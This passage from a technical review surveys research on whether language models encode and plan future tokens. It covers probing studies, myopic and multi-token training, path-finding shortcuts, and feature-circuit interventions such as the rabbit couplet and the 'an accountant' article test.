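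On the grammar, whose sentences run from 16 to 67 symbols, the prompt shared the most information with the state that determines the next token. By offset 11, the shared information had fallen to about a fifth of that. A larger model, with 0.3 billion parameters, showed the same rapid decline. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained nonlinear probes on that model to predict the exact token at each offset. The probes clearly beat random guessing only for the next token, and the researchers call these results inconclusive. Each probe took every state at every layer of the prompt as input, so a failure to find the token may well come from the size of the input.

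The results were different for path-finding, where the prompt lists the edges of a graph in random order and the model has to write a path from node 1 to node 2. With two nodes to find in between, the prompt shared more information with the second than with the first. With four, the shared information stayed fairly high all along the path. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, as a person might.

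The task's design makes this plausible but also less remarkable. Exactly two edges touch the goal, one for each correct path, whereas at least four leave the start in the short version. The second node is therefore one of two candidates that can be found by searching the list for "2", while the first takes more work to find. Training also differed from ordinary next-token training because the loss covered only the answer. The states on the edge list were not trained to predict the next item in the list, so anything useful the model computes there serves later positions. On ordinary text, each state must also help predict its own next token.

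In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to guess the heights of random British adults, 60 guesses in a row. They ran each model 69 times from different starting heights, and fitted linear regressions from the hidden state at one token to the number written some tokens later. These lists of numbers showed a third pattern, in which the share of variance explained (R²) dropped steeply with distance.

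Then they fixed the distance at eight tokens, which runs from a comma to the third number after it, and fitted a separate regression at each point in the list. This time R² rose as the list grew, to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1 for Qwen.

Yan and colleagues attribute the rise to the model's growing familiarity with its context. A prompt written by a person differs slightly from anything the model would write, so many continuations seem plausible at first and an early plan soon shifts. As the model's own output fills the context, the uncertainty shrinks and the plan settles. Another experiment gives this idea some support. The models continued lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve, and when the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after genuine samples and 9.4 after samples it had written itself. But for Qwen, the difference was not significant in any of the seven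 conditions.

The rising R² has a simpler explanation. Both models always chose the most probable token, which often leads to repetition, and once a list follows a pattern, its recent numbers determine the later ones. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far ahead, though the task needs no planning. The regressions are also fragile because they use 3,584 or 4,096 inputs and only 69 lists, and Yan and colleagues describe no test on lists left out of the fitting. Overfitting would inflate the scores at every point, so it doesn't explain the rise, but it makes a value near 1 hard to trust. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test free text.

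### Why the distances differ

Much of the disagreement comes from whether researchers test for exact tokens or broad properties. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 70% chance of writing each token as expected. The chance that the next eight tokens all match the expected wording is then only about 6%, and even a perfect decoder of the model's internal state could not recover a token that has not yet been randomly sampled. The topic is the same in nearly all of the possible wordings, so it remains readable much further ahead. Always taking the most probable token, as Dong and colleagues and Yan and colleagues did, removes the randomness, but the model can still do the computation for later tokens only when it reaches them.

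How far ahead the information extends also depends on the kind of text. In the artificial grammar, each symbol depends mostly on nearby ones. In path-finding, the prompt narrows the last step to two candidates before the model has written anything. Natural text mixes the two, with set phrases that run for several tokens and sentences that could continue in many ways. A single figure for how far ahead models encode text would be an average over very different cases.

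The nonlinear probes on the grammar found nothing clear past the next token, while a linear map recovered the subject of a whole paragraph, even though a nonlinear probe can find information that a linear one cannot. These studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the readout. Pochinkov and colleagues provide the best comparison because they applied two readouts to the same states. The linear map was better on subject, and the transplant through the model's own layers was better on details. As with GPT-J, some of those details may come from the upper layers, which can fill in what usually goes with a subject.

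### Continuations that the model does not take

A state may also contain information about text that never appears. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used graphs that each had two correct paths, which met only at the start and the goal, and decoys that led elsewhere. For graphs that the model solved, they measured how much the prompt's code shared with the correct path that the model did not write, and divided this by how much it shared with a decoy. The ratio was 7.6 on short paths and 1.45 on long ones. For models trained to predict two tokens at once, the ratios were 6.3 and 1.8. The two correct paths share no intermediate nodes, so overlap with the path taken cannot explain the result. The researchers call this branch awareness.

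*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) gives three possible explanations for why a decoder can recover an alternative from a model's state. The state may encode relations in the environment that imply the alternative, such as which nodes are next to the goal. The model may have computed the alternative's outcome by tracing both routes before it wrote one. Or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct the alternative from other information in the state. More than one of these explanations can be true, and decoding accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish them.

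The third reading applies least to Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, because they trained the network that compresses the prompt states only to reproduce those states, without using the paths. But the first reading remains fully open. Both correct paths end at a node next to the goal and the decoys do not, so a code that captured the goal's neighbours would share more with the unused path than with a decoy, even if the model had never followed that path.

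Sion proposes a separate test for each step of the argument. To show that a state contains an alternative, a researcher should change the alternative while keeping the model's choice the same, and compare the probe with decoders that see only the prompt, the choice or the list of candidates. To show that the model computes the alternative, the researcher should vary how much searching the task requires and look for matching changes inside the model. To show that the alternative affects the choice, the researcher should alter the alternative's representation and see whether the choice changes. Sion's own experiments cover only the first step.

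One experiment gave Gemma-4-31B graphs in which it chose between two actions, each leading down a separate branch towards a reward. A probe of the model's state just before the answer was used to predict the node two steps down the branch the model did not choose. The graphs came in pairs, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe was right on both graphs. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, no better than chance. A decoder that used a few features of the text and the model's choice reached 19.5%.

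Much of that failure came from the probe, which could not reliably identify even nodes named in the prompt. It represented each candidate by a fixed vector for its label. When Sion instead used the hidden state at the place where the prompt mentions the candidate, the best probe got about 69% of pairs right on development data. But the graphs had only two nodes at that depth, one on each branch, and a decoder that found the node on the chosen branch and then picked the other one got 82%. The probe could therefore have appeared to read the abandoned branch without any information about that branch beyond the two labels.

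Sion then redesigned the graphs to block this shortcut. The two graphs in each new pair had the same choice and candidates, and differed only in which of two nodes on the abandoned branch led to a reward and which to a dead end. The prompt mentioned both nodes before the lines that differed, so their hidden states were the same in both graphs. A decoder given only those states and the choice must give the same answer for both graphs, so it can be right at most half the time. The probe scored 52.1%, not significantly different from half. The same kind of probe identified the continuation on the chosen branch 75.6% of the time, so the low score was not simply due to an insensitive probe.

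When the differing lines came before the two nodes, accuracy on the abandoned branch rose to 70.3%. In that order, the nodes' own states can encode which one leads to the reward, and the probe has access to those states. Sion treats these last results as exploratory and does not conclude that Gemma lacks any representation of the abandoned branch. The results also do not contradict the branch awareness that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured, because their models were trained on 16 million graphs of a single kind and both paths were correct. In Sion's graphs only one branch is correct, and the model may not need a detailed record of the other.

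## Why the information is there: experiments that change the training

The training loss at "in" does not include the prediction of "York", but the state at "in" also affects later losses. When the model predicts "York" after "New", attention reads the states at "in", "Garden" and every other earlier token. A poor prediction of "York" can therefore be partly due to what the model computed at "in", and training adjusts that computation too. In this way, next-token training can teach a model to prepare for later words. To find out how much this happens, researchers have changed the training and observed what the model loses or gains.

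### How a later loss changes an earlier state

The training program nudges each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight rises. A transformer uses the same weights $\theta$ at every position. To see where the gradient comes from, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$ and add up the contributions:

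$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j.$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the loss on the prediction made at position $j$, and $\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$ measures how that loss responds to the computation at position $i$. The inner sum starts at $j=i$ because a later computation cannot affect an earlier prediction. In a grid of positions $i$ and $j$, the diagonal terms, with $j=i$, include the effect of the computation at "in" on the prediction of "New". The off-diagonal terms, with $j>i$, include the effect of that computation on the predictions of "York", "City" and every token after them. These terms push the model to compute things at "in" that help later predictions, even if those things don't help predict "New".

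A passage of 64 tokens has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones. Even so, when Wu and colleagues measured both parts over the training of Pythia-410M, an open language model, the diagonal part was consistently larger.

They call the two possible explanations pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the off-diagonal terms would have trained the model to compute features at "in" that help predict "York" but not "New". A breadcrumb would be a feature such as "somewhere in Manhattan", which helps predict "New" now and "York" one step later. A probe would find "York" in both cases.

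### Removing the later losses

The test is to train a model without the off-diagonal terms, which Wu and colleagues call myopic training. The model runs as usual, and attention at "New" still reads the state at "in". But the training program treats that state as a fixed set of numbers, so the loss on "York" cannot change how the model computed it. The position at "New" still learns to search the earlier states and use whatever it finds there. Formally, the weights $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if

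$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta),$$

meaning that, with all past states held as they are, no other weights for the current position would predict the next token better on average. Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent without the off-diagonal terms arrives at such weights, though under assumptions, such as convexity, that real networks do not meet.

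The myopia gap is the loss of the myopic model minus the loss of an ordinary one. If it is small, breadcrumbs are enough for nearly all of the performance. A particular ordinary model could still pre-cache, so Wu and colleagues added a second measure, the local myopia bonus. They freeze a trained ordinary model and train another to predict the next token using the frozen model's states for all earlier positions. The new model doesn't have to prepare for later tokens, so it should clearly beat the ordinary model if that model had been giving up much accuracy on the next token to help predict later ones.

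### A task that needs preparation

To check that ordinary training can produce pre-caching at all, Wu and colleagues built a task in which it pays. At each position $n$ the model receives a random number $x_n$ from a bell curve and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n.$$

With the switch at 0, the answer is the current number. With the switch at 1, it is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers $x$. The sine for $x_n$ can therefore affect only the answers at the next ten positions. A two-layer transformer can compute this sine in the first layer, as soon as $x_n$ arrives, so that the second layer only has to add up ten stored values. Otherwise, the second layer has to collect ten raw numbers and compute ten sines at once, which is much harder for a small network.

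Wu and colleagues trained ordinary and myopic two-layer models on 30 million sequences for each of four values of $p$. The table shows the error divided by $p$. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

| Training | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.3$ | $p=1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The myopic models did barely better than always answering zero, and no better at $p=1$. In the ordinary models, a linear probe could read the sine of the current number from the state after the first layer, but could read the sines of earlier numbers only after the second. The probe could not have computed the sine itself, because the correlation between $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ is practically zero. The ordinary model computed the sine of each number even at $p=0.01$, when there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten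 positions needs it.

The experiment shows that the off-diagonal terms can train a transformer to prepare for later positions. But the numbers are random and independent, so the model can't predict later ones. It stores a processed version of a number it has already seen. Pre-caching in this sense covers any useful preparation, including a processed record of past inputs, so a model can do a lot of it without representing any later token.

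Wu and colleagues tested a less artificial task, multiplication. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on ten million problems with numbers of up to eight digits, written last digit first. When the first number had at most three digits, ordinary and myopic models were both almost perfect. When the first number had four digits and the second had eight, the ordinary model got 99% right and the myopic model got 26%.

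Wu and colleagues also padded the numbers with zeros to test whether a model would use the extra positions to compute. A padding zero is trivial to predict, so anything else the model works out there is for later tokens. The ordinary model did better with longer padding. The myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5% when the padded length increased from five digits to ten. They suggest that a myopic model gains nothing from the extra positions and has more trouble finding the right digits in a longer input.

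### The gap on natural text

On ordinary text the gap was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 design from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens and measured the average loss per token on new passages:

| Model | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, with past states from the frozen ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

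The myopia gap is 0.12, so the myopic model gave the right token about 11% less probability on average. Reading earlier tokens lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model kept about 94% of that benefit. The myopic model was slightly better at the start of a passage, since all of its computation could go toward predicting the next token, but it fell behind as the number of earlier tokens grew.

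The local myopia bonus was only 0.02, so the ordinary model gave up very little accuracy on the next token for the sake of later ones. The bonus doesn't measure how much the model prepared, because a model with spare room in its states can prepare with almost no loss of accuracy.

Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what a model of this size does with text. But their evidence for natural text consists only of loss measurements. They did not probe the myopic GPT-2 to see whether later tokens were still as easy to read from its states, which would have directly tested why Pal and colleagues could find "York" in GPT-J.

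They then trained Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters on ten million passages of 64 tokens, with and without the off-diagonal terms. The gap in loss between the two versions grew with model size from 70 million parameters upward. They judged that pre-caching was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

These runs started from the published Pythia models because there was too little data to train the larger ones from scratch. This makes the size of the gap hard to interpret. A short period of myopic training might not erase the preparation the models had learned in ordinary training, in which case the measured gap is too small. The sudden change of objective could also have disrupted the larger models more, which would make the gap too big. And in passages of 64 tokens, preparation has little opportunity to help with later words. The growth of the gap with model size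 is the study's most interesting result for understanding current models, but also its least secure. A model of 2.8 billion parameters is small today, and neither of two follow-ups from 2026 repeated the test on a larger one.

### A third route: shared weights

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe a mechanism they call circuit sharing, in addition to pre-caching and breadcrumbs. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation it learns because it helps predict the next token in some places may also run where it doesn't help. For example, a model that learns to work out a building's city at "in", where the city comes next, might also do so at "Garden", where the next token is "is". Myopic training does not remove circuit sharing, since the loss at "in" still adjusts weights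 that the model also uses at "Garden".

They split the gradient for a given state into three parts: a direct part from the loss on the next token, a pre-cached part from later losses that depend on the state, and a shared part that does not pass through the state. They trained a small model twice along the same path, which let them add up how much each part had contributed to a feature that a probe had found in the finished model.

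One test used a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Such models encode the whole board, including squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. For those squares, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −4.69 to 2.74), while the pre-cached contribution (0.55 to 3.05) and the shared contribution (2.93 to 9.91) were both positive. Information about these squares therefore enters the model's states by both indirect routes, more through sharing than through pre-caching. Probes also decode these squares less accurately than the ones that matter for the next move.

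Rofin and colleagues then trained tiny language models on simple children's stories. The myopic models had a loss of 3.29, against 2.53 for the ordinary ones. This gap of 0.76 is six times the one Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, although the models were smaller, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the gap simply grows with size. However, the two studies used different text and methods. Wu and colleagues let each position continue to train the weights that extract information from earlier states. Rofin and colleagues cut the gradient one step later, after that extraction, so their myopic models got less training in how to extract that information. This may explain some of the extra gap, which would then reflect poorer extraction as well as the lack of preparation.

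The myopic models learned grammar about as well as the ordinary ones, judging by probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations between words. The feature that did depend on pre-caching was a token's position in the original story, which a model has to infer because it sees only a 64-token extract.

Their experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained open model, comes closest to the question of "York". They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They deleted one feature at a time and measured the ratio of the change in the model's predictions at later positions to the change in its next-token prediction. A high ratio means that the feature mainly serves later positions. Separately, they trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five steps ahead from hidden states, and checked which features the maps relied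 on.

If pre-caching made later tokens readable, the maps should have relied most on features with high ratios, but at every distance they tended to rely more on those with low ratios. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It fits the simplest account of linear probes, in which they find "New" in the state and guess "York" from it, since the features that matter most for "New" have low ratios. But the ratios describe the finished model and reveal little about its training, and a linear map would miss pre-cached information that only the model's own later layers can decode. The features with extreme ratios, both high and low, tended to concern code and other formal text, so look-ahead may work differently in programs than in stories.

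### Giving the two jobs separate states

If a model uses one state both to predict the next token and to provide information to later positions, the two functions may interfere with each other. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* by inserting a dummy token after every real one. The model predicts the next token from the state at the dummy token, which only nearby later positions can read. All later positions can read the state at the real token, which isn't used directly to predict the next token.

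Monea and colleagues trained models of five sizes on 20 billion tokens each. Separating the two jobs with dummy tokens lowered the loss by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.68 billion. The dummy tokens also give the model an extra step of computation, so they ran a control with the same extra step in which the dummy token's state does both jobs. At the largest size, the control achieved 0.048 of the 0.068 reduction. Separation itself accounts for 0.019 to 0.021 at all five sizes, so the total gain grows with scale because of the extra computation. The gain from separation is also about the size of the local myopia bonus in GPT-2, although the two experiments differ in nearly everything else.

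Monea and colleagues measured how strongly the loss $k$ tokens ahead affects a position, relative to that position's own loss, for distances up to 512. In the separated model, later losses affected the real tokens more at every distance than they affected tokens in a standard model, and they affected the dummy tokens less. Much of this effect must reflect memory, because a state that helps a prediction 300 tokens later is far more likely to store something about the text so far than to encode a particular upcoming word.

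### Training on several future tokens

The converse experiment adds pressure to look ahead. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, gave a model $n$ output heads on top of shared layers and trained all of them together from the start:

$$L_n = -\sum_t \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_k(x_{t+k} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

With $n=3$, the loss at "in" has terms for "New", "York" and "City", all predicted from the text up to "in". To keep the comparison fair, the shared part has one layer removed for each layer added in heads. When the model writes, it can ignore the extra heads and use only the next-token head, so any improvement has to come from better shared states.

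On code, models trained this way did worse than next-token models at small sizes and better at large ones. With 7 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of code, predicting four tokens raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt from 30.0% to 33.8% on one set of short programming tasks, and from 22.8% to 24.0% on another. On ordinary language, summaries improved but multiple-choice scores did not, and those scores fell slightly when models were trained to predict four tokens. On school maths problems, predicting two tokens raised scores after 200 billion tokens of training but lowered them after 500 billion.

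The models became better at predicting later tokens. On code, an average of 2.5 of every 3 drafted tokens passed the check, and Gloeckle and colleagues note that ordinary models, like those studied in Future Lens, predict later tokens less well. Czinczoll and colleagues' comparison of probes, described earlier, suggests the same.

Better performance need not come from looking ahead, though. Gloeckle and colleagues themselves suggest that predicting several tokens may help by giving more weight to hard choices. If the model cannot predict at "in" whether the answer is New York or Los Angeles, an ordinary loss counts the error once, for "New". A loss over three tokens counts it again for "York" and for "City". In their simplified calculation, a hard choice gets a weight of $n(n+1)/2$ and an easy token a weight of $n$, so 10 against 4 when $n=4$. Training then puts more emphasis on the tokens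 that decide how the text continues, which would help even if the model never represented "York" in advance.

### Later tokens that are easy when their turn comes

Path-finding is the clearest example of what next-token training can fail to teach. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) used graphs in which several separate paths lead out from a start node and only one reaches the goal. The model is given the edges, the start and the goal, and has to write the path. Only the first step is hard, because each later node has a single edge leading onward.

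The easy way to choose the first node is to trace the path backwards from the goal. But next-token training shows the model the correct path so far, so for every later node the model can look up the previous node in the list of edges and copy its neighbour, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. Their models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same kind they were right about once in $d$ attempts, where $d$ is the number of paths. This is the same rate as guessing the first node. When the researchers forced a model to start down a random path, it followed that path to its end almost every time.

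A later loss can train an earlier position to prepare only while there is loss left to reduce. Once the model can copy each later node from the one before, the later losses and their gradients are close to zero. The off-diagonal terms of the double sum are then close to zero too, and nothing teaches the model to trace the path backwards. In the sine task, by contrast, the model could not produce the later answers without preparation. "York" is more like the nodes on the path. It is easy to predict once "New" is in the text, so the loss on "York" does little to train the model to work it out at "in". This may be why the myopia gap is small on natural text.

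Bachmann and Nagarajan tried two remedies. Training the model to write the path in reverse, from the goal to the start, made the task learnable even for models trained from scratch. When they instead hid the correct path during training, so that the model had to predict all the nodes from the graph alone, models solved some of the easier graphs but could not even fit the training data on most of the others.

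Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, repeated the test with graphs of two paths with five nodes each. Next-token models stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they got. Adding a loss on one more token raised accuracy to 100% with half a million examples. They also tested a tree that branches at every node, where copying doesn't work. Next-token models improved there with more data and more parameters, but models trained on several tokens still did better in most settings, so copying is only part of the reason next-token models fail.

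Another part, according to their analysis of a simplified two-layer transformer, is that the layers have to learn together. To find the middle node of a three-node path, the first layer must attend to the goal and the second must find the node that points to it. Under next-token training, each layer gets a useful signal only if the other already works. The extra head is trained to predict the goal directly from the first layer's output, so that layer can learn its part separately. Huang and colleagues observed the same pattern of attention in a standard eight-layer model on larger graphs. The benefit depends on the task. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle where the model finds true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, predicting seven tokens raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5%. On Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 64.9%.

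### Summaries of the rest of the text

A loss on the next few tokens doesn't help if the important token is further ahead. *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used longer paths, of lengths six and eight, and found that a loss on one extra token no longer solved the task. Even four extra heads were not enough at length eight. But a single extra head trained to predict which nodes would appear in the rest of the path, regardless of order, led to perfect accuracy at both lengths.

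For real text they preferred a learned summary of what follows a token, because much of that text is irrelevant to the token or unpredictable. They trained a second language model to read from right to left, and trained the main model's extra head to predict the hidden state that this reverse model computes from the rest of the text. The table gives percentages for models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. On the maths and code benchmarks, a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

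| Benchmark | Next token only | Plus the token after it | Plus a learned summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 76.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 53.1 | 55.2 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.5 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 34.2 | 30.9 | 35.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 65.7 | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 47.8 | 54.1 | 54.1 |

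The next-token model scored highest on school maths and trailed on competition maths by an amount within the margin of error. The summary also roughly doubles the computation needed for training, because the reverse model is as large as the main one. A gain of a few points for twice the computation suggests that next-token training already captures most of what matters for these tests. The large differences appear only in puzzles where an early token depends on a later one that is trivial to predict once the model reaches it.

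Next-token training can also reach the same result more slowly. In another artificial task, Mahajan and colleagues had models write groups of related items in which the label that ties each group together comes last. Every method eventually produced perfectly consistent groups, but the models trained on the learned summary did so in fewer steps. Similarly, Gloeckle and colleagues found that small models learned to complete repeated, invented two-token names far better with a loss on two tokens, but this advantage was gone at 100 million parameters.

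Some developers now routinely include such a loss. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) names DeepSeek-V3 and Ling-V2 among the large models trained to predict several tokens. Finding "York" in the state at "in" of one of these models would be no evidence about what next-token prediction teaches, because they were trained directly to predict later tokens.

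## Whether models use the information: interventions on planned words

To test whether a model plans, researchers have to change what it encodes about a later word and see whether the text changes. Decoding a later token is not evidence of planning, as Hanna and Ameisen argue with their example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6. Experiments on training can explain how a feature arose, but they don't show what the finished model does with it.

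Hanna and Ameisen define planning by two conditions. In forward planning, a representation of a later word, at offset 2 or beyond, causes the model to output that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to it. For example, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". If a representation of "accountant" is active at "is" and makes "an" more likely than "a", the model has planned backward from the noun to the article.

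The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" probably meets only the forward condition. A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But "is" is easy to predict without knowing the capital, so the representation probably doesn't affect that word. Future Lens and the decoding studies by Dong, Pochinkov and their colleagues test neither condition.

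### Transcoders and feature circuits

To alter a model's representation of "accountant", researchers first have to locate it. Hanna and Ameisen did so with transcoders, and so did Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A transcoder is a separate network that imitates an MLP of a finished model. From the MLP's input $h$ it computes

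$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{m} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec},$$

where $\hat{m}$ is its estimate of the MLP's output and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. The vector $z$ is much longer than $h$ (163,840 numbers per layer for Qwen-3), and its entries are features like those of a sparse autoencoder, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active and checking which tokens it makes more likely. A feature that is most active on "accountant" and raises the probability of that word becomes the "accountant" feature.

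With transcoders in place of the MLPs, researchers can calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the output, and map these contributions as a feature circuit. The calculation holds the model's attention patterns fixed, so a circuit shows what information attention moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. Transcoders also imitate the MLPs imperfectly. For both reasons, a circuit is only a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers test by zeroing or multiplying features in that model and observing the output. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their circuits for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they describe come from that quarter.

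### The rabbit couplet

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" by the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose "rabbit" only at the end of the second line, by combining the rhyme with the subject.

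The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, and the model wrote lines that ended in "habit", such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, since "like a starving" no longer fitted. In the circuit for the word "like", the "rabbit" features had raised the activity of features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. So the couplet meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, which they modelled on this experiment.

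In another test, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature taken from a different poem, intervening at one token position at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 randomly chosen poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the injected word. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the "green" feature led to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line no longer rhymes, but it leads naturally to its last word. In one of the successes they print, the "rabbit" feature instead produced a line about a "timid hare".

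The injections show that the state at the line break can determine how the line ends. They are weaker evidence of how often the model plans without intervention, because the researchers inserted the word. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence, since those features were already active, but it was done in only a few examples. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed such features in the other poems or the model didn't always plan.

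Anthropic repeated the rabbit test on a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a different tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained one network to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. The description of the state at the line break mentioned "rabbit" as the likely ending. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt a state from both the original and the edited description, and added the difference between the two to the model's own state at the line break.

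When the edit was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as a line ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". This is evidence of forward planning in a 2026 model, but only weak evidence of backward planning, because "His hunger was like a" suits a mouse as well as a rabbit. The couplet had also been public for about a year, so Opus 4.6 may have been trained on it, and memorisation may partly explain why "rabbit" was active at the line break.

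### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

The rabbit and carrot example is persuasive, but a few examples from a closed model cannot show when planning appears. Hanna and Ameisen therefore tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences where the article depends on the noun after it. They used 458 descriptions of professions and objects; 353 required "a" and 105 required "an".

Since "a" is much more common than "an" in English, a model can get most cases right by always choosing "a". Recall of "an", the share of cases calling for "an" in which the model chose it, is therefore more informative than overall accuracy. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". Recall rose through the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and exceeded 0.8 at 14 billion.

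A parallel task with numbers makes it unlikely that small models fail because they can't work out the noun. After a story in which four of five dogs leave, the model has to write "there is 1 dog" instead of "there are". The small models got the number right but the verb wrong, writing phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but did not use the answer in time to choose the verb.

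The circuits of the larger models contained the expected chain. Features for accounting at the word "is" activated features that raise the probability of "accountant", and these activated features that raise the probability of "an". Where a model had chosen the right article, Hanna and Ameisen set its planning features to zero, which reduced that article's probability. Where a model had chosen the wrong one, they multiplied its planning features by five, which sharply raised the probability of the right article. Multiplying the same number of randomly chosen features did not help.

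Both effects appeared almost only in cases that called for "an". This makes sense if the model uses "a" by default and needs information about the noun only to choose "an". Boosting also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. These mid-sized models had far fewer planning features active when they failed than when they succeeded, so they failed at least partly because they didn't activate the noun strongly enough in time.

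The "accountant" feature could also favour "an" directly, if its vector happened to resemble the one that the decoder associates with "an". In that case there would be no intermediate step, and the model would not be working backward from "accountant". To check, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features while holding all other features fixed, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. The effect was much weaker, and boosting hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore passes through other features.

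A more serious objection is that "an accountant" may be a single item in the model's implicit vocabulary, like the multi-token names that Feucht and colleagues studied. Writing "an" would then just begin a long word and involve no planning for a separate one. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models do the same in "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1" is unlikely to be a stored unit.

That reply covers the verbs, and two of the researchers' other results bear on the articles. When they supplied the wrong article, the best models still produced the intended noun in 30 to 40% of cases, so the noun can appear without its usual article. When they boosted the planning features in the middle of unrelated stories, models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. If article and noun formed one unit, the models should have written both. The objection therefore looks weaker, though it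 may still hold for some common phrases.

Even so, the planning distance is very short. Counting from "is", "an" has offset 1 and "accountant" has offset 2. Working out the noun at "is" also improves the prediction of the next token, "an", so ordinary next-token training can teach it without any pre-caching.

The ability was uneven across languages. In Spanish, where "el" or "la" depends on the noun's gender, recall of "la" never rose above 0.6. The models had few active planning features there, and changing them had little effect. Qwen-3 is stronger in Chinese, which places a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English does in "a loaf of bread". Hanna and Ameisen replaced one sentence's planning features with another's, for instance those for a bird with those for a painting, and checked whether the measure word changed to match. It did in about 20% of cases in the smallest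 model and 52% in the largest, but these percentages are rough because the test used only ten sentences.

### Couplets in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen also looked for the longer planning that Lindsey and colleagues had found. They gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics. The larger models completed over half of them with a proper rhyme, and the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 60%, or 80% when matching vowels also counted.

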